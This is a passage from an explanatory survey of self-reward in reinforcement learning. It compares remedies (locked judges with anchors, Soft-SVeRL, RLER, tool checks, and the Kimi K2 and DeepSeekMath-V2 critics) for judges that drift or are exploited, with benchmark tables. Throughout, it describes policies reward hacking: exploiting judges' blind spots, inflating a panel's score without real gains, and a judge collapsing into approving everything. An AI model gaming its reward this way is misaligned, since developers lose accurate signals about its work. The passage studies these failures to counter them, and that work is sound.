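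An imperfect anchor has to cover more outputs than a perfect one. If the anchor's gap is 0.65, like that of the hypothetical verifier in the opening section, it has to cover nearly one output in four when used with the cups judge.

These shares apply to the questions on which the judge is misleading, and a developer usually doesn't know which those are. Labelling takes less work for questions about images than for image generation. A person can count the cups once to mark all eight answers, but has to check each of a prompt's twelve pictures separately.

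A developer could also give each correction more weight. If the developer checks one output in sixteen and multiplies each correction by sixteen, the average reward equals the true one, however bad the judge is. But when checked, a right answer that the judge rejected would earn 16, and a wrong one that it accepted would earn −15. One such value would outweigh the other rewards in its group. A few anchors therefore work better if the developer can aim them at likely errors or use them to estimate the errors in other outputs.

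### A locked judge with a few anchors

Chen and Pan's repair for Scale-RAE addresses two problems. Updates can damage the judge, and the policy can exploit a judge that no longer changes.

For the first 250 updates, the judge shares the policy's changing weights. The training code then freezes a copy of the judge and uses it for the self-reward in the remaining 1,750 updates. The delay lets the judge follow the policy's early changes, but it seems to matter little. Without anchors, the panel's score fell almost as far with this judge as with one frozen from the start.

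The locked judge scores each picture four times, once as it is and three times with increasing amounts of noise mixed into its compressed representation. The code adds the four scores and standardises the totals within the group of twelve pictures. To score well, a picture has to match its prompt even when partly obscured, so one fragile detail should be less likely to produce a high score. The noisy versions don't need to be decoded into pixels for scoring.

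The policy's current weights also score each picture, but only to show where the judge would have drifted if it hadn't been locked. For each picture, the drift is:

h = current score − locked score

A large positive *h* means that training has made the model more generous in its scoring for that picture. The code averages h² over the group and smooths the average over time. At a coverage of 1/16, it uses anchors when the smoothed average is in the top quarter of its last 200 values, and only for the three pictures with the highest *h*. That is a quarter of the pictures in a quarter of the updates, or about 1,300 of the 21,000 pictures drawn after the lock over a whole run.

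The anchors come from HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, the panel that earlier only measured quality. The code converts the panel's score to the same scale as the self-reward by comparing it with scores for the original model's pictures. A picture that scores higher than 84% of those gets about +1. The converted score replaces the picture's self-reward.

The last step extends the correction to the other nine pictures in the group. The code fits a straight line to the difference between anchor and self-reward:

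correction = b₀ + b₁h

Suppose b₀ is 0.1 and b₁ is −0.4. A picture with a self-reward of 1.2 and a drift of 2 falls to 0.5. One with a self-reward of 0.9 and a drift of 0.25 stays at 0.9 and now ranks higher. In the experiments, b₁ remained negative after the lock, so the correction lowered the rewards of pictures that the current weights had come to favour. In updates without anchors, the locked self-reward applies unchanged.

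The table gives the averages over five runs for each trained version, on the same benchmarks as before.

| Reward for Scale-RAE | Share of pictures with an outside score | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.5 | 76.9 | – |
| Locked judge alone | 0 | 44.9 | 74.5 | 2.51 |
| Panel alone | All | 51.5 | 77.8 | 7.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | All | 56.0 | 79.0 | 10.38 |
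| Locked judge, regular anchors | 1/16 | 54.4 | 78.3 | 2.64 |
| The same, with noisy views | 1/16 | 58.5 | 80.5 | 2.88 |
| Full method | 1/16 | 60.2 | 81.3 | 2.91 |
| Full method | 1/32 | 57.5 | 80.1 | 2.72 |
| Full method | 1/64 | 53.5 | 78.0 | – |

The full method outperformed training with an outside judge that scored every picture, by 4.2 points on GenEval (95% confidence interval from 2.2 upwards) and 2.3 on DPG-Bench. Each update also took less than a third of the time. Excluding ties, human raters found the full method's pictures more faithful to the prompt than the Qwen-trained model's in 61% of comparisons. They had no clear preference on visual quality.

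Most of the recovery came from adding anchors to the locked judge, which raised GenEval by 9.5 points. The noisy views added another 4.1, and choosing anchors by drift and extending the correction added 1.7. The anchored model needed the noisy views to beat the model trained with Qwen, the outside judge. Noisy views don't replace anchors, though. With noisy views and regular anchors on only 1/64 of the pictures, GenEval reached just 50.1. Choosing anchors by drift helped most at this low coverage, where it added 3.4 points, and made almost no difference at 1/4.

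Locking the judge also reduced the need for anchors. With a locked judge and anchors on 1/16 of the pictures, the panel's score fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.27 with a shared judge and anchors on 1/4 of the pictures. However, the panel was no longer an independent measure, because it was supplying part of the reward.

The repair also worked on Show-o2. The full method at 1/16 scored 79.2 on GenEval and 86.5 on DPG-Bench, compared with 76.8 and 85.9 for the Qwen judge and 73.0 and 85.0 before training. The lead on DPG-Bench is only just distinguishable from chance.

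The Qwen judge may not be the strongest possible rival to the self-judge. Both were asked whether the picture matches the prompt. Huang and colleagues found that BAGEL learned much more from a judge that read the prompt back than from one scored on "yes", so Scale-RAE might have learned more if Qwen had been asked a different question.

### Labelled examples for a judge that shares weights

Dash and colleagues kept the judge shared and tried to keep its judgements accurate by training it to judge. Their text-only method, Soft-SVeRL, adds three kinds of training to the checklist reward under which the judge had come to approve everything.

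The model practises judging on labelled examples, each with a prompt, a response, one requirement and the correct verdict. The method's judging uses no other outside evidence.

The model also practises judging on replayed examples, its own recent responses labelled by its own votes. It votes eight times on each requirement. The training code stores the item as met if six or more votes are yes and as failed if three or fewer are, and it stores nothing if four or five are. This gives the judge practice on the responses it has to score, but if six or more votes share an error, that error enters the training data as a correct answer.

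Finally, a penalty discourages yes votes on responses that failed at least one requirement. It applies to every yes vote on such a response, including those for requirements the response met, which may be why a heavy penalty worked less well. But if the judge wrongly approves every requirement, the response counts as a complete success and escapes the penalty. Once a judge approves everything, only the labelled examples still discourage it from doing so.

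| Version, after 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 73.89 |
| Labelled examples, three votes, heavy penalty | 74.77 |
| Lighter penalty | 75.56 |
| Lighter penalty and replay | 76.27 |
| Lighter penalty, replay and eight votes | 77.02 |

Each change added less than a point, or about four of the benchmark's 541 prompts, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain. All four versions used labelled examples, so the table can't show how much the outside labels contributed.

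With separate verifiers, the same starting model reached 84.20% (GPT-OSS-20B) and 85.00% (GPT-OSS-120B), but those runs lasted 500 steps, five times as long. The model had reached 82.41% and 84.00% with these verifiers after 200 steps, which suggests that training length explains only part of the gap, though there is no comparison at equal length. The 100-step runs are also too short to show whether the stabilisers prevent collapse or delay it, since the 19-point fall without them was measured after 400 steps.

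### Several policies in place of one

Tan and colleagues tried to correct the votes of one text-only model with those of others. Their method, RLER, trains two or more policies at once, each on a different part of the questions, and pools their answers to choose the pseudo-label. The reward is a mixture of the strict vote and each answer's share of the pooled samples:

r = α · (1 if the answer matches the pooled majority, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) · (the answer's share)

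The weight α is higher when the policies agree and are confident. When they disagree or lack confidence, a minority answer keeps some credit, and the update uses fewer of the majority answers. After training, the code merges the policies into one model.

On competition mathematics, two pooled policies raised average accuracy to 37.5%, compared with 33.0% for ordinary voting, 35.3% for the best rival self-reward and 38.9% for correct labels. On the arithmetic problems, four pooled policies reached 71.5%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary voting and 93.2% for correct labels. Pooling also preserved more of the rare right answers than ordinary voting did. The trained model solved 75.8% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 60.2% after ordinary voting and 89.2% before training.

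The extra policies bring in no outside evidence, because they all start from the same weights and differ only through random sampling and training on different questions. In the two-policy run, the pooled answer was at first only 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the average policy's. This advantage grew to 4.9 points, then shrank to 2.1 by the end. Any error the original model makes reliably is likely to survive in every copy. For example, if a vision-language model counts only six cups because it overlooks half-hidden objects, four copies of it would probably all count six.

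Tan and colleagues' corrections to ordinary voting allow a rough comparison between labels and extra policies. Pooling the votes of four policies, without the other parts of RLER, gave 67.6% on the arithmetic problems, about the same as correcting a random 10% of one policy's false acceptances. Correcting 30% did better than the full four-policy method. Finding false acceptances requires checking right answers too, but where labelling is practical, a modest number of labels can do as much as several extra policies, which multiply the memory needed for training.

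### Checks by a program

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds outside evidence to the voting method TTRL by running code. A language model acting as verifier turns each response's calculations into a short Python program, runs it, and compares the result with the response's answer. A response that passes gets extra votes when the system chooses the pseudo-label.

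Suppose five responses to the ladybird question give 22, three give 19, and a passing response counts for five votes instead of one. If two of the 19s pass and none of the 22s do, 19 wins by 11 votes to 5. If two of the 22s pass as well, 22 wins by 13 to 11.

The checks improved on ordinary voting for all five text-only models, by an average of 1.5 to 2.9 points across three mathematics benchmarks. Only one model's results are broken down by difficulty, and its gain on MATH-500 was 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2.0 on the hardest. The paper's largest relative gain, 31.6%, is a rise from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

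Code can catch errors in a calculation, but it can't check the premises the calculation starts from. If a response miscounts the dots as seven, six and nine, the program adds them correctly, returns 22 and confirms the wrong answer. This matters more for images than for mathematics, because the part of the answer that most needs checking comes from the picture. A useful tool would have to analyze the image too, as an object detector does.

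Such a detector could also label the generator's own pictures as right or wrong, and a developer could train the judge on these labels. That would improve on Dash and colleagues' replay, where the judge itself supplies the labels. The detector's labels would cover only what it can recognise, so it might catch a third cup but not a cat facing the wrong way.

### Where a label is worth buying

A label is most useful when the model's answers are divided. In the cups example, one label would reverse the advantages from the vote, giving +1.29 to the three right answers and −0.77 to the five wrong ones. If all eight answers had been 6, every reward would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the label.

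The person labelling a question only needs to judge whether the voted answer is right, not supply the right answer. If the voted answer is wrong, the question is dropped. Tan and colleagues' run without false acceptances effectively worked this way and reached 96.0%.

However, labels bought only where the answers are divided give a misleading estimate of the model's accuracy, because they miss the unanimous errors that Zhang and colleagues found. To estimate how often the model is wrong, a developer needs a random sample that includes confident answers. If 30 of 200 randomly chosen accepted answers are wrong, the error rate among accepted answers is about 15%, give or take 5 points.

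Random audits differ from additional verifiers in the same way. In the earlier example, the judge accepts 70% of wrong answers on any one check, and 40% of wrong answers pass every time. Requiring an answer to pass five checks lowers the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 42%, while auditing one answer in six with correct labels lowers it only to 58%. But the audit catches a sixth of the errors that always pass, and the five checks catch none of them. Additional verifiers can also catch some of these errors if they don't all miss the same ones. Extra checks therefore suit scattered errors, and audits are safer for shared ones, although each audit may need a person.

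### Self-critics in large-scale training

Two technical reports on large text-only models describe self-criticism that depends on evidence from elsewhere.

*Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot AI, uses a critic built from the same model for requests with no answer key, such as creative writing. The critic compares pairs of responses against written criteria, and its preferences become the reward. It first learns to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot AI keeps updating it on responses to tasks with checkable answers, hoping that the standards it learns there will carry over to open-ended tasks. That they will carry over is an assumption, because recognising a correct proof and a faithful description may take different skills. Kimi K2 was trained on many rewards, so its overall results don't measure how well the critic worked.

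*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the company DeepSeek, trains a model to write mathematical proofs. DeepSeek first trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and predict the grades that experts had given them. A second model, also trained on expert judgements, checks whether the faults the verifier reports are real. The proof writer is rewarded when the verifier rates its proof highly and when it grades its own proof accurately, so admitting a fault earns a higher reward than hiding it.

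As the proofs improved, grading them became harder, and DeepSeek replaced the experts with repeated verification in the later rounds. A proof received full marks if many attempts found no genuine fault. This makes labels much cheaper, but if the verifier missed the same fault every time, the flawed proof would receive full marks and become a training example for the next verifier.

The remedies differ mainly in what they bring in from outside the model.

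| Remedy | Outside evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Locked judge with anchors, Chen and Pan | Preference-model scores for 1/16 of pictures | 0.4 seconds more per update than the locked judge alone |
| Soft-SVeRL, Dash and colleagues | Labelled judging examples | Preparing the labels, and up to eight verdicts per requirement |
| RLER, Tan and colleagues | None | Two to four times the memory in the runs above |
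| Tool checks, Liao and colleagues | Results of running code | A verifier call and a program for each response |
| Kimi K2's critic | Preference data and checkable tasks | Continued training of the critic |
| DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier | Expert grades | Experts' time at first, then many verification attempts per proof |

### Do the anchors have the same blind spots?

Anchors also have blind spots that a policy can exploit. When Chen and Pan used regular anchors without noisy views, GenEval peaked at 54.4 with 1/16 of the pictures anchored. It fell to 53.1 at 1/4, and to 51.5 when the panel scored every picture and there was no self-reward. Meanwhile, the panel's own score rose by 0.12 at 1/16 and by 1.39 when it scored every picture. The extra optimisation therefore raised the panel's score without making the pictures match the prompts better. Using the panel sparingly kept most of its benefit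 and gave the policy less opportunity to exploit it.

That isn't evidence that the panel misses the same errors as the self-judge. The anchors removed most of the damage from self-reward, so the panel must have disagreed with the self-judge about many of the pictures the policy was exploiting. But any error that both accepted would have gone uncorrected.

Models with separate weights can still make the same errors. Scale-RAE's language model is Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the outside judge in the comparison was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the same family. Lu and colleagues' text-only results suggest that checks are less useful within a family. In the panel, HPSv2 and PickScore are both adapted from CLIP, so they may well miss the same flaws, and averaging their scores wouldn't reveal this.

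A direct test would need people to identify a set of wrong pictures. Suppose they identify 200, of which the self-judge accepts 140 and two possible anchors accept 60 each.

| | Accepted by anchor, of the 140 the self-judge accepts | Accepted by anchor, of the 60 the self-judge rejects | Wrong pictures that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | 42 (30%) | 18 (30%) | 21% |
| Anchor B | 56 (40%) | 4 (7%) | 28% |

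The anchors have the same false acceptance rate, but B is worse for this model because its errors coincide with the self-judge's. The comparison should hold the type and difficulty of the picture constant, since a crowded scene can confuse any judge. It should also include correct pictures, because an anchor that rejects nearly everything would score very well in this table.

The researchers would then have to repeat the test during training. Rewarding a policy with both judges reinforces pictures that both wrongly accept, so a small initial overlap between the judges' errors could grow.
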